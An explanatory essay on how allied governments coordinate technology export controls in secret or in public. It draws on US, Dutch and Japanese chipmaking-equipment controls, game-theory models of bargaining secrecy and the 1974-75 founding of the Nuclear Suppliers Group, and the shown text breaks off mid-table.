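# Confidential and public coordination with allies on technology export controls

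## What allied governments coordinate, and what they can keep secret

An export control is a national law that bans sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires a licence to do so. Governments use these laws mainly to keep rivals from getting weapons and the technology for making them. Few technologies come from a single country, so a government that restricts one usually has to persuade the other supplier countries to restrict it too. In confidential coordination, governments withhold from the public the content, and sometimes the existence, of their talks or understandings. In public coordination, they openly state the agreement, the demand or the link between their measures. Governments usually mix the two, so identifying exactly what is secret in a given case takes some care.

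### How an export control works

Most of these controls concern dual-use items, meaning goods or technology with both civilian and military uses. That definition is too broad to enforce, since it would include lorries and laptops, so each government keeps a control list that specifies which items need an export licence, often by measurable technical thresholds. The European Union's list, for example, covered rechargeable battery cells that store more than 350 watt-hours per kilogram until November 2026, when the threshold rose to 500, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). A firm exporting cells that store 400 watt-hours per kilogram therefore no longer needs a licence.

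A company that wants to ship a listed item applies to its national authority for a licence. Officials consider the item, the destination and the end user (whoever will operate the item), then grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Some applications face a presumption of denial, which means officials refuse them unless there is a strong reason to approve. Governments also restrict particular end users by name. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of dual-use controls, publishes an Entity List of foreign companies and other bodies. Shipping an item to anyone on that list can require a licence even where shipping it to another buyer in the same city would not.

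One recent penalty involved all of these parts. In December 2020 BIS put SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, on the Entity List. Applied Materials, a Californian company, had been selling SMIC ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts. Freifeld and Ward reported for Reuters that the company made 56 more shipments in 2021 and 2022, sending the machines to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China, without ever applying for a licence. BIS (2026) announced a settlement of about $252 million, which was twice the value of the goods (about $126 million) and the most that the statute allows. Routing the machines through South Korea did not remove the need for a licence, because US law also covers reexports, which BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines as shipments of a covered item from one foreign country to another.

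### Why one country's control is not enough

Even if perfect enforcement kept every American machine from SMIC, SMIC could still order one from Japan. This is called backfilling, when one country's firms make the sales that another country's controls have stopped. The country with the controls loses the revenue, and its rival still gets a machine.

Chipmaking equipment is a good example because a few firms make most of it. Five companies hold an estimated 80–85% of the world market, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. ASML alone has about 83% of the market for lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern with light. Its most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and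 the previous generation are deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines.

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, and at first it did so alone. CSIS, in *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*, pointed to two holes in that policy. Some of the necessary machines have no American maker, so a ban on American sales could not touch them. For the rest, Dutch and Japanese firms could take over the orders that American firms now had to turn down. (CSIS is a research institute in Washington.)

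How much backfilling then took place is harder to establish. The House Select Committee got sales data from all five companies and found that the non-American ones earned substantially more from restricted Chinese buyers as US controls tightened, though this revenue dipped slightly in early 2025. BIS likewise reported in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) that Chinese companies of concern had kept buying equipment made outside the United States. But both bodies were arguing for wider controls. China was also buying more from all five companies, with total purchases rising 66% between 2022 and 2024, to $38 billion, so the Dutch and Japanese firms would probably have sold more in any case.

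Trade statistics do not settle the matter either, because American companies also ship equipment to China from Singapore and Malaysia. KrASIA, a business news outlet, reported that China's direct equipment imports from the United States had fallen by more than 34%, to about $2 billion, while imports from Singapore and Malaysia had reached records of $5.7 billion and $3.4 billion. Part of the apparent loss in American sales was equipment shipped from those two countries instead.

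Some of the business also went to Chinese toolmakers. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argued that broad American controls, imposed alone, gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to redesign their factories to work without American machines. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that China gained market share in six segments of the equipment industry between 2019 and 2024. An agreement among allies can stop the allies from backfilling, but it cannot stop Chinese toolmakers from selling to Chinese chipmakers, and may well bring them more customers.

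### The Wassenaar Arrangement and the foreign direct product rule

Governments already have a standing forum for agreeing on what to control, the Wassenaar Arrangement. It dates from 1996 and succeeded CoCom, the informal Western committee that coordinated controls against communist states during the Cold War. Its 42 participating states include the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Russia, but not China. They keep two common lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use items, and change them by consensus at meetings in Vienna. The WTO calls these decisions politically binding, meaning that they create no legal duty. Each government writes the lists into its own law and reports certain transfers and refusals to the others, but it decides every licence application itself, so two members with identical lists can treat the same Chinese customer differently. Consensus also lets any one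 member block a new entry, and the European Commission has cited reports that Russia did so for emerging technologies. Even without Russia, the forum would be poorly suited to planning a policy against China, because by its own description it is not directed against any state or group of states.

The United States can also reach foreign suppliers without their governments' consent. American law covers goods in the United States, American goods anywhere, and foreign products in which controlled American content exceeds a set share of the value (25% for most destinations and 10% for a few embargoed ones). Under foreign direct product rules, the United States also claims control over certain goods made abroad with US technology or software, depending on the type of product and its destination, buyer or use. The rule that BIS issued for chipmaking equipment in December 2024 covers a foreign machine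 bound for China if the machine contains a chip from a factory that uses American tools. BIS presumes that every chip comes from such a factory, so in principle the rule covers almost any machine of the specified types, whoever built it. BIS exempted shipments from countries with equivalent controls of their own and from a list of partner countries, which includes Japan, as the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) notes in its guide to the rule. The exemption matters a great deal in negotiations because an ally that adopts its own control keeps authority over its own firms, while one that holds out can't be sure how long the exemption will last. The House Select Committee recommended applying the rule to allied equipment if the allies did not align their controls.

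### Five things that can be secret separately

People often call an arrangement of this kind secret or public as a whole. But the governments involved have at least five things to disclose or withhold, and they can decide on each one separately:

1. That talks are taking place.
2. What each government asks for and what it offers.
3. That the governments have reached an agreement.
4. What the agreement says.
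5. That a particular national measure results from it.

A government can publish a new export control in full without acknowledging the foreign request behind it. The Netherlands and Japan did roughly this in 2023. In January they reportedly reached a deal with the United States on chipmaking equipment. On 8 March the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, informed parliament by letter of new controls on DUV lithography, without mentioning the United States, Japan or China. Later that month Japan announced controls on 23 types of equipment, to apply whatever the destination, and its trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, told a press conference that Japan did "not have one particular country in mind". CSIS thought the two governments probably left the agreement out of their announcements to lower the risk of Chinese retaliation. Withholding acknowledgement can be useful even when the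 other side knows about an agreement, as China did by April, when its officials at the World Trade Organization asked the three countries to notify the organization of their plans.

Anyone can look up who belongs to Wassenaar, when it normally meets and what is on its control lists. Its deliberations are confidential, so an outsider can see a new entry without learning which government proposed it, which ones resisted or what changed their minds.

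The EU has recently been open about the link that the Dutch and Japanese left out. With some decisions stalled in the Wassenaar Arrangement, member states accepted further commitments outside the consensus process and reported them to the European Commission in May 2025 and April 2026. The Commission then added EU-only entries to the common list, including chipmaking equipment in the 2026 update, and cited those commitments as the reason, according to National Law Review.

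A government can publicly pressure its allies without saying exactly what it wants. Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce responsible for BIS, threatened unilateral action if countries including the Netherlands and Japan did not align with American restrictions, but he did not specify which ones they had failed to match. Bits&Chips, a Dutch trade publication, guessed that he might mean the servicing of machines already in China, which the Dutch government reportedly still allowed.

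Governments can disclose the five items separately, but disclosing one can reveal something about another. Publishing the text of an agreement reveals that it exists, and publishing a national measure reveals part of the text. Analysts could compare Japan's 23 types of equipment with the American controls and see that they matched, without Japan releasing the terms of any deal. The comparison does not reveal what the United States offered, which items Japan refused to add or how strictly Japanese officials intend to treat licence applications. A government may be able to keep those parts of an agreement secret even after it publishes the rule.

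### Why the rule itself is usually public, and when it is not

Governments nearly always publish the rule, because exporters have to know what they may not ship and customs officers have to know what to stop. It is also hard to impose a fine as large as $252 million on a company that could not read the rule it broke. The US export control statute of 2018 states that effective controls require "a clear understanding both inside and outside the U.S. Government" of which items they cover.

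Exporters tend to want more disclosure than they get. US rules from 2022 and 2023 restricted equipment for Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but largely left sellers to work out which factories those were. Companies asked BIS to name the factories. In January 2024 an official said the agency was working on it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing Less Unintended Effects From Chip Controls* (2024). In December 2024, BIS added a batch of companies to the Entity List alongside its new equipment rule.

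The EU has a further reason to publish its controls, because 27 national authorities issue licences for a single market. The European Commission (2025) justified its EU-only entries by the need for "simultaneous uniform public controls" in all member states. Even when one member state adopts a control alone, it notifies the Commission, which publishes the national list in the Official Journal. Other member states may then require licences for the same items, as Global Sanctions described in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). A Dutch control that stayed private would not get this support from Germany or Belgium.

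There are exceptions that let a government act on an ally's request without publishing anything. The simplest is the individual licence decision. If an item is already on the control list, officials can stop a sale by refusing the application or leaving it undecided, and only the seller and its customer need to know. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China by withholding licences. This method works best for a product with one maker and a few buyers, and it can't stop sales of items that are not on the list.

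BIS can privately send a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that specific items now need a licence, including items that no published list covers. BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, ahead of the October rule. A lawyer quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2023) complained that the letters treat firms unequally, because a firm that receives one may lose a sale to a competitor that did not. BIS has also used private documents to loosen controls. After companies complained about the effects of the 2022 rule, a BIS official said, the agency "definitely scrambled" to write authorisations for individual firms.

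A letter binds only the company that receives it. Letters may be enough for a few months when there are only three American toolmakers to cover. They would not be enough for several hundred parts suppliers, because a firm that BIS had missed could supply the parts instead, as easily as a foreign firm could.

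## Deciding whether to negotiate in private

A government that wants an ally to restrict a technology has to decide, before the first meeting, who outside the talks may learn of the request. Political scientists have studied a similar decision since the 1990s using game theory, in which each side picks its best move given what it expects the other to do. Most of their models concern enemies in a crisis who go to war if they don't reach a settlement. When allies fail to agree on controls for chipmaking equipment, the ally keeps selling it, or the initiator (the government that opened the talks) tries to impose its own controls on the ally's firms. Only some of the models' results hold in this milder setting.

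### Audience costs and the case for going public

An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers for backing down from a public commitment. The standard model comes from Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In this model, two leaders want the same prize, and at every moment each can attack, back down or escalate by holding out in public a little longer. A leader who backs down loses the prize and incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on.

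Neither leader knows how willing the other is to fight, and both want to seem eager, so simply claiming resolve reveals little. Holding out in public is more informative because the longer a bluffing leader does it, the more the domestic audience will punish that leader for backing down. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience, typically a democracy, is always less likely to back down. More surprisingly, he found that publicly observable military strength has no direct effect on which side backs down once the crisis has begun.

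*Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt, 2014) solves a simple case in which each leader knows the other's costs. For example, war might cost each side 6, while audience costs rise by 3 a month for leader A and by 1 a month for leader B. After two months, A would lose as much by backing down as by fighting, so from then on A will not back down. B reaches the same point only after six months. A's harsher voters therefore lead B to concede at once, since B can work this out on the first day and waiting would only add to the cost of conceding.

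But Özyurt's main result is that this advantage can reverse. Suppose there is some chance that either leader is stubborn and will never concede. An ordinary leader can then hold out and hope to pass for a stubborn one. A loses a lot by waiting, so A will keep waiting only if B is fairly likely to concede soon, and in equilibrium B does concede at the faster rate. If B hasn't conceded after a while, A therefore has good reason to think B is stubborn. B builds a reputation for stubbornness faster than A does, and can gain the advantage. This happens when the odds that a leader is stubborn exceed the value of the prize divided by the cost of war. With a prize worth 2 and a war costing 6, a probability above 25% is enough. Harsh voters are therefore least useful to a leader when the prize is small compared with the cost of a fight, as is probably the case in most disputes between allies over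 a list of machine parts.

Nobody has a good measure of how large audience costs are. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, described the usual explanation, which is that leaders who foresee large costs never back down, so researchers never observe those costs. Özyurt pointed to historical studies which find that leaders make explicit public threats only occasionally. For example, George H. W. Bush openly threatened Saddam Hussein in 1990, but both he and Bill Clinton kept their policy on Bosnia vague. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, went further and rejected the view that states routinely tie their own hands by making it impossible or ruinous to go back on a commitment. He argued that they avoid doing so because they want to be free to stay out of the wrong war.

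A weaker version of the mechanism probably applies among allies. A president who promises that the Dutch will match American controls by June will look foolish in July if they haven't, and Dutch officials know it. But few voters have a view on lithography. Any punishment is more likely to come from a handful of legislators and the American toolmakers that are losing sales. They would complain about Dutch sales whether or not the president had promised anything, so the promise may add little pressure.

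### When both sides commit in public

A public commitment can also be a bargaining tactic. In a 2005 model by Bahar Leventoglu and Ahmer Tarar, each negotiator can promise voters at home a certain minimum before the talks, and suffers politically for bringing back less. A negotiator who has promised a lot can truthfully tell the other side that accepting a modest offer would be politically damaging.

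Suppose two allies are dividing a benefit worth 10, a figure invented for illustration like the others here. If neither makes a public promise, they get 5 each. If only one publicly promises to get 7, that one gets 7 and the other gets 3. If both promise 7, they settle on 5 each, but each loses 1 for breaking the promise and ends up with 4. Each negotiator therefore does better by promising, getting 7 instead of 5 if the other makes no promise and 4 instead of 3 if the other does. So both promise, and both get 4 when they could have had 5. Leventoglu and Tarar found this trap where the two negotiators would lose fairly similar amounts by breaking their promises. Secret talks can avoid it, because a promise that voters don't hear gives no leverage, so neither negotiator has a reason to make one.

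Tarar and Leventoglu (2009), in *Public Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, then modeled bargaining in which the two sides can go to war. They assumed that each side knows everything about the other, which removes the usual explanation for war, that one side misjudged what the other would do. War could still break out when both leaders used public commitments for leverage. They also suggested that a leader who declares the disputed thing indivisible may just be trying to win a large concession, and that the two sides can still compromise.

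This argument doesn't depend on hostility between the parties, so it applies to allies better than Fearon's does, with failed talks as the bad outcome instead of war. Suppose an American official announces that all servicing of advanced machines in China must stop, and a Dutch minister tells parliament that the Netherlands alone decides what Dutch engineers may do. Taken literally, the two statements leave nothing to discuss. In private, the same two people might agree within a day to stop servicing at certain named factories.

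Negotiators can end up in this position without planning to gain leverage. David Stasavage's 2004 article *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* models representatives who bargain for constituents who are unsure whether their representatives are loyal to them. When constituents can watch, a representative has a reason to show loyalty by taking a harder line than the situation calls for. Negotiating in private removes that reason, but it also prevents constituents from seeing whether a representative gives away too much. A trade minister whose country has one very large toolmaker is in a similar position, with a strong reason to sound tough while the toolmaker's employees are listening.

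The rank of the negotiators also matters. Katagiri and Min, who studied how governments signal in crises, warned that talks that start between leaders, before lower officials have worked through the issues, are less likely to stay private and more likely to turn into posturing. They had Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un in mind, but the same reasoning would apply to a summit that opened with a demand about immersion lithography.

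### Private threats and private promises

Fearon's model includes no separate penalty for giving in to a public threat. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) adds one by giving the receiver of a threat a domestic audience, as the sender already has. The sender threatens in public or in private, and the receiver then gives in or resists. A public threat is more believable because the sender will suffer at home for dropping it, but it also makes giving in more damaging for the receiver, whose own public will see it. Kurizaki found that these two effects can offset each other, so that a private threat the receiver only half believes works as well as a public one it believes completely.

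Suppose the receiver of a threat loses 4 by giving in, another 3 from anger at home if people find out, and 6 if there is a war. If the threat is public and certain to be carried out, the receiver loses 7 by giving in and 6 by fighting, so it fights. In private, it loses only 4 by giving in, so it will do so if it thinks the threat is more than two-thirds likely to be real, since two-thirds of 6 is 4. A private threat with 70% credibility therefore succeeds, while a public threat with 100% credibility starts a war.

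Kurizaki's historical case is the Alaska-Canada border dispute. Theodore Roosevelt privately warned British leaders that he would impose the American line by force if arbitration failed, and in 1903 the British member of the tribunal voted with the Americans.

This result applies well to allies, perhaps even better than to a crisis. A government that gives up territory after a private threat still has to explain the loss, while one that adopts an export control after a private warning can present it as its own policy on its own security grounds, as the Dutch and Japanese did in 2023. A public American ultimatum would have made that harder. The initiator still needs the ally to believe the warning. The United States showed in October 2022 that it will restrict its own firms without waiting for other countries, but an ally may well doubt a private warning that Washington would apply the foreign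 direct product rule to the ally's machines over its objections.

Promises have the opposite problem, since a private assurance is easy to give and an enemy has no obvious reason to trust it. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, argued that secrecy can make such an assurance credible. If a leader with strong opposition at home secretly reassures an enemy, the enemy could publish the exchange and cause a scandal that would hurt the leader politically. A leader who takes that risk probably means what he says. Yarhi-Milo tested the idea on Richard Nixon's secret assurances to China's leaders in 1972 and on the secret talks between Israeli officials and the Palestine Liberation Organization that produced the first Oslo accord in 1993.

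An initiator normally wants its ally's government to stay in office, but a secret promise to stop selling to China still gives it leverage over the ally. If the ally keeps selling, the initiator can reveal the promise, and China may then punish the ally for a deal it never kept. This risk should make the ally somewhat more likely to comply. The threat is crude, though, because carrying it out even once would make other supplier countries unwilling to confide in the initiator.

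### Third countries as the audience

In most of these models, the audience is domestic. Brown's (2012) dissertation on American military bases abroad, *The Sound of Silence*, argued that leaders who hide cooperative talks are often hiding them from other states. A later article, also called *The sound of silence*, contrasted this with two older explanations: that negotiators want to conceal their bargaining positions, and that they want to use or avoid domestic public opinion.

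The dissertation opens with two negotiations between the United States and Britain over naval bases. Between June and August 1939, the two governments negotiated secretly over bases in Trinidad, Bermuda and St Lucia. Officials then burned nearly all of the records at the urging of Sumner Welles, the US under-secretary of state, and neither government acknowledged the arrangement until March 1946. But in August 1940 the two governments announced that they were negotiating over bases on eight British possessions, in exchange for fifty old American destroyers. Both countries were democracies in both years, so their institutions can't explain the difference. The outbreak of war is the obvious candidate, but war had also changed what American voters would tolerate, and two cases can't separate the effect of the war itself from the effect of that change in opinion.

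Brown's larger dataset separates them better. He collected data on 218 rounds of negotiation and 59 agreements on US base rights from 1939 to 1971, and tested what predicted whether leaders acknowledged the talks, made concessions and reached agreement. A state's power position in the international system influenced all three, even after he controlled for domestic political factors. He also compared Denmark's and Norway's negotiations with the United States between 1951 and 1953. Denmark acknowledged its talks, which exposed it to scrutiny from abroad, while Norway kept its talks secret and so could deny them.

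This is the closest evidence to the export-control case, because the parties were friendly governments trying to cooperate. It is limited because the United States was a party in every round and a base is hard to hide once construction starts. But the main point fits the Dutch and Japanese silence about Washington in 2023, which was probably meant for Beijing more than for voters. Another ally can also be an interested third country. If Japan learns that the Netherlands received something for its cooperation, Japan will want the same.

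Bils and Smith (2025), in *The logic of secret alliances*, examine why states would form a military alliance in secret, when the usual purpose is to deter an enemy and an enemy can't be deterred by an alliance it doesn't know about. In their model, any alliance against a common enemy combines its members' forces, but the enemy also learns from a public one that a state it had thought friendly is an adversary. If the enemy was very unsure who was on which side, this second effect dominates and the members prefer secrecy. Bils and Smith use this to explain why secret alliances were normal before the First World War and almost disappeared in the Cold War. With only two blocs, everyone already knew who was on which side, and nuclear weapons made open alliances much better at deterring attack.

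The model can explain secrecy between Washington, Tokyo and The Hague even though they have been open military allies for decades. Chinese officials could know about those alliances and still be unsure how far the Netherlands would go in restricting trade. An openly trilateral deal in early 2023 would have shown them much of the answer. Each further round of Dutch controls leaves less to reveal, so this reason for secrecy should weaken.

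Export controls also avoid the main drawback of a secret alliance, which is that it can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it. If the Dutch refuse an export licence for a machine, it stays out of China even if Chinese officials never learn the reason. The initiator therefore loses much less by hiding the agreement, as long as it wants to deny the technology rather than use the threat of denial to deter the rival from doing something.

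Bils and Smith found a side effect that may matter more here. When states can form secret alliances, public alliances deter less. One possible explanation is that a country without a public alliance might still have a secret one, so having a public alliance does less to distinguish a country from the rest. Similarly, Chinese buyers who suspect that governments make secret deals over machines might no longer take any supplier's silence as a good sign. It would then make sense for them to stockpile from every supplier, including those that have agreed to nothing.

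### An illustration: the ally that refuses in public and joins in private

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, an initiator asks an ally to stop selling a machine to a rival. The ally gains 10 from joining, counting both its own security and whatever the initiator has offered. It loses 4 in sales, and another 8 from retaliation if the rival learns of the ally's role.

The ally refuses a public deal because its gain of 10 is less than its cost of 12, of which 8 comes from retaliation. In private, it faces retaliation only if someone exposes the deal. If the chance of exposure is p, the expected cost is 4 + 8p, so the ally joins when p is below 0.75. Secrecy can therefore be quite poor, since an ally that sees a 50% chance of exposure still expects a net gain of 2.

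That threshold depends on what provokes the rival. The example assumes that the rival punishes the ally for cooperating with the initiator. Suppose instead that half of the retaliation is for the control itself, which the ally has to publish. The ally then loses 8 for certain if it joins and a further 4 if its role comes out, so it joins only if the chance of exposure is below 0.5.

Secrecy saves the initiator a payment to the ally, but a secret promise is easier to break because no legislator or journalist can ask why the machines are still shipping. Suppose, with the original numbers, that the ally would keep a public promise 90% of the time and a secret one 60% of the time, and that a kept promise is worth V to the initiator. A secret deal is then worth 0.6V. A public deal is worth 0.9V minus the payment, which must be a little over 2 to cover the ally's shortfall, or the ally will refuse.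 This assumes that the initiator pays up front and that the ally's other figures stay the same. The public deal is better when 0.3V is more than 2, or when V is more than about 6.7. If V is 5, the initiator expects 3 from the secret deal and about 2.5 from the public one. If V is 10, it expects 6 from the secret deal and about 7 from the public one.

This assumes that the ally must choose between a public deal and no deal. An ally that knows the initiator would settle for secrecy will demand a larger payment. If the chance of exposure is 25%, a secret deal is worth 4 to the ally and an unpaid public deal is worth −2, so the ally will want a payment of 6 to go public. The initiator should then choose the public deal only if V is above 20. The table gives the same calculation for other chances of exposure.

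| Chance of exposure | Ally's expected gain from an unpaid secret deal | Extra payment needed for a public deal | Public deal is better if V exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 8 | 26.7 |
| 25% | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 13.3 |
| 75% | 0 | 2 | 6.7 |
| 90% | −1.2 | 0.8 | 2.7 |

At 90%, the initiator must pay the ally 1.2 even for a secret deal, so going public costs only 0.8 more. A government that leaks a lot or badly wants the control should lean towards public deals. An initiator in the middle can save money by convincing the ally early that it won't negotiate in private, but it then risks ending up with no deal if the ally thinks the payment is too small.

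The initiator can change some of these numbers. If the ally's fear of exposure works as Yarhi-Milo suggests, and raises the chance that it keeps a secret promise from 60% to 80%, the threshold at 25% exposure rises from 20 to 60. A good way of checking on the ally would have the same effect. The initiator can also try to lower the chance of exposure, but that has drawbacks. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) models a hostile state that acts friendly while it plans something else. To keep the plan hidden, the state has to monitor its own officials and restrict what they tell each other, which makes the plan worse. Yoder and Spaniel concluded that where such concealment is difficult, the absence of any sign of hostility is real evidence of a state's good intentions.

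Allied trade officials face the same problem, even though they aren't plotting against each other. The engineer who knows which vacuum pump matters may not be among the dozen people with access to the talks, so the secret list may name the wrong pump. Suppose V is 15 and the chance of exposure is 25%. The secret deal is then worth 9 to the initiator and the public deal 7.5. If bad drafting makes the secret deal a fifth less valuable, its value falls to 7.2, and the initiator does better with the public deal.

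### What a leak does to the next agreement

The illustration covers one deal, but the same few supplier countries will have to agree again whenever the technology changes. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2026) studied how leaks affect this kind of repeated relationship. In their model, members of two groups meet repeatedly, and each side chooses peace or conflict at every meeting. Some groups are "bad" and always choose conflict. Before each meeting, one side can send a private message of reassurance, at some loss to itself. Each person remembers only the last encounter, and only hazily.

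The payoffs fit allied export controls well if peace becomes "restrict" and conflict becomes "sell". If both countries restrict, each gets 1. If both sell, each gets 0. If only one restricts, it loses an amount L and the country that backfills gains an amount G, which the model puts between 0 and 1. A country should therefore restrict only if it thinks the chance that its partner will restrict is at least L/(1 + L − G). When L is 1 and G is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds. Reassurance helps because it can raise a doubtful partner's estimate to that level. If backfilling is so profitable that G is more than 1, the partner would sell even if it were certain that the other country was restricting. Reassurance is then useless, and the initiator has to change the payoffs with money or threats.

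Gyarmathy and Lukyanov found that completely private messages make conflict between two normal groups start less often and don't prolong it once it has started. Even a small chance of leaks changes this, because a leak creates a public record that everyone in later meetings can see. A leaked success can lead to permanent peace, and a leaked failure to permanent distrust. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov recommend public pledges where people will reliably treat one visible success as a reason to trust, and private channels where they won't.

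The effect is permanent largely because of the assumption about memory. Trade ministries keep files, and a Dutch official can look up whether the Americans kept their word in 2019, so one embarrassing leak is unlikely to fix anyone's opinion for good, though it could still do harm for some years. In the illustration, exposure reduces the ally's payoff by 8 and leaves the initiator's unchanged. A real initiator that expects to ask the same ally for another control in two years should also count its own loss from a leak, which makes the secret deal look somewhat worse than it does in the table.

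## Opening the talks: whom to approach first

A government that has chosen private talks still has to decide how many suppliers to invite, which one to approach first, and what to offer a supplier that would rather stay out. The United States faced these decisions in 1974, when it began to organise the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for exporting nuclear equipment and materials. Declassified American and British records cover the founding in unusual detail. The French side is harder to study because France has closed its nuclear archives.

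### India's test and the supplier outside the system

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. Its plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied without safeguards, the inspections that check that nuclear material isn't going into weapons. The reactor used American heavy water. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), Kissinger, then secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

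Exporters already had the Zangger Committee, which kept a list of items to sell only under safeguards. But the committee's job was to interpret the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which France had refused to sign, and France stayed off the committee. Two months before India's test, American officials warned that other suppliers might ignore the list if they expected France to sell the same items without safeguards. This was the backfilling problem in another industry. Charles Van Doren, a US official, later told the British that France had found the committee's approach unacceptable because of its link with the treaty, according to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based on British archives. Any new group would have to be separate from the treaty if it was to include France.

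### Seven governments or twenty

In August 1974 Fred Iklé, who ran the US arms control agency, and Winston Lord, Kissinger's head of policy planning, sent Kissinger a paper on the format of the talks, *Action Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. It described two possible meetings. One was a low-visibility meeting of the seven main suppliers: the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union. The other was a well-publicised conference with about nine more countries, including the Netherlands, Sweden, South Africa and India.

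The large conference would bring in Sweden, the Netherlands and Australia, which were among the strongest supporters of non-proliferation, and it would look less like a cartel. But there was no obvious limit on whom to invite. Mexico, Argentina and Brazil would also want to come, and the total could pass twenty. India could hardly be left out of a conference that size, and Iklé and Lord expected it to obstruct the talks. They also thought some governments would restrain their exports in practice but would not promise to at a large public conference, like the hypothetical ally that refuses in public and joins in private.

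If every government has to agree, a larger group is much less likely to reach agreement. Suppose each government has a 90% chance of accepting a given text, a figure invented for illustration, and decides independently. A group of seven would all accept it 48% of the time, and a group of sixteen only 19%. In practice, governments watch each other, so the odds depend heavily on which governments are waiting for which others.

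The State Department's regional bureaus mostly argued for whichever format suited their own countries. The European bureau leaned towards the small meeting because France was more likely to attend. The East Asian bureau wanted the large one because Japan might dislike a small group that resembled a cartel. On 7 September, Kissinger chose the small meeting. Iklé and Lord had suggested that the seven could call themselves a nucleus that might grow later, to soften the exclusion of everyone else.

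### Moscow before Paris

Kissinger had decided in early August to begin with Moscow and Paris. The Soviet Union was not yet a major nuclear exporter, but it had co-sponsored the NPT with the United States and generally followed its rules, so it was likely to agree and would give up little by doing so. He exchanged notes with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, in August and September. In the Oval Office that September, he told Gromyko that if the two of them could agree on safeguards, "then we could go to the Europeans", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

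The danger in this order was that the allies would think the superpowers had settled the matter between themselves. Kissinger raised it directly with Gromyko, whose note had hinted that Moscow might prefer a two-country deal. An American issues paper, the Ford Library's *Nuclear Export Controls and Non-Proliferation*, lists avoiding such a deal as one of two main aims of the talks that followed. Walter Stoessel, the US ambassador in Moscow, argued that other suppliers could resist or get round controls agreed by only two countries. The Soviet side was noncommittal at first, but by the end its negotiator personally favoured a conference of exporters.

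In October Kissinger agreed that Washington should give its closest allies, Britain, Canada and West Germany, the five American proposals and tell them about the approaches to Moscow and Paris. It also mattered that the proposals were only a basis for discussion, because if the Americans and Soviets had finished a text together, France would have had to accept or reject it without changes.

The early Soviet answer proved useful in December, when President Ford met the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, in Martinique. Because Kissinger had approached the Soviets before the French, he could tell Giscard that the Soviets had agreed in principle. He could also tell him that they had repeatedly asked the United States to join them in pressing other countries to sign the NPT, and that Washington had refused to press France.

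### Why the others waited for France

By 21 December Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to attend. West Germany would come only if all the key suppliers did, including France. Japan had not replied, and American officials doubted that it would join without France. France's decision was therefore likely to determine whether West Germany and Japan attended too, and pressing either of them harder would have achieved little. West Germany's attendance became more urgent early in 1975, when American officials learned that it was about to sell nuclear technology to Brazil under safeguards they considered too loose.

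Iklé had gone to Paris in late November to explain the proposals. The U.S. Embassy in Paris reported in *French Views on Coordination of Nuclear Export Policy* (1974) that the French preferred bilateral talks and were hostile to any multilateral body that would make and apply rules. One French official objected that special restraints would discriminate against less industrialised countries. Another asked whether an American hold on a West German reactor sale to the Soviet Union was not "commercial interference". The French also confirmed that they were negotiating to sell reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, to Pakistan and South Korea.

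In other meetings French officials worried about joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, ending up isolated at the conference, and looking like a "renegade" on proliferation. In Martinique, Giscard complained that CoCom had once taken three years to clear an electronics sale to Poland. Kissinger answered that the new group would agree on safeguards and leave each country to make its own sales. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from that meeting, he offered France preliminary talks so that there would be "no surprises", and Ford promised not to act until French experts had come.

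During the several months of bilateral talks that followed, the French told the Americans about safeguards they planned to adopt voluntarily, including one on any reprocessing plant that a customer might build later. Washington was relieved, and decided not to brief other governments in case it offended Paris. A British official heard about the plans anyway, so keeping them secret now depended on London too. The official asked that the news stay within a small circle there and not reach the French, according to *Page 36 from FCO 66751* (2023), a summary of a Foreign Office letter.

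*Pages 39-40 from FCO 66751* (2023) records that the Americans first suggested Paris as the venue and the French proposed London instead. Hosting the meeting might have made France look like one of its sponsors.

### What Kissinger promised

France agreed in April 1975 to attend an exploratory meeting, on conditions that its foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, set out in a letter. Kissinger's reply of 18 April addressed the French concerns almost one by one. The State Department's *Exploratory Meeting of Nuclear Suppliers* (1975) reproduces the reply in full.

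| French concern | Kissinger's assurance |
|---|---|
| The other suppliers would isolate France | Decisions by common agreement, without pressure on individual suppliers |
| The suppliers would seem to be ganging up on their customers | Confidential and informal meetings |
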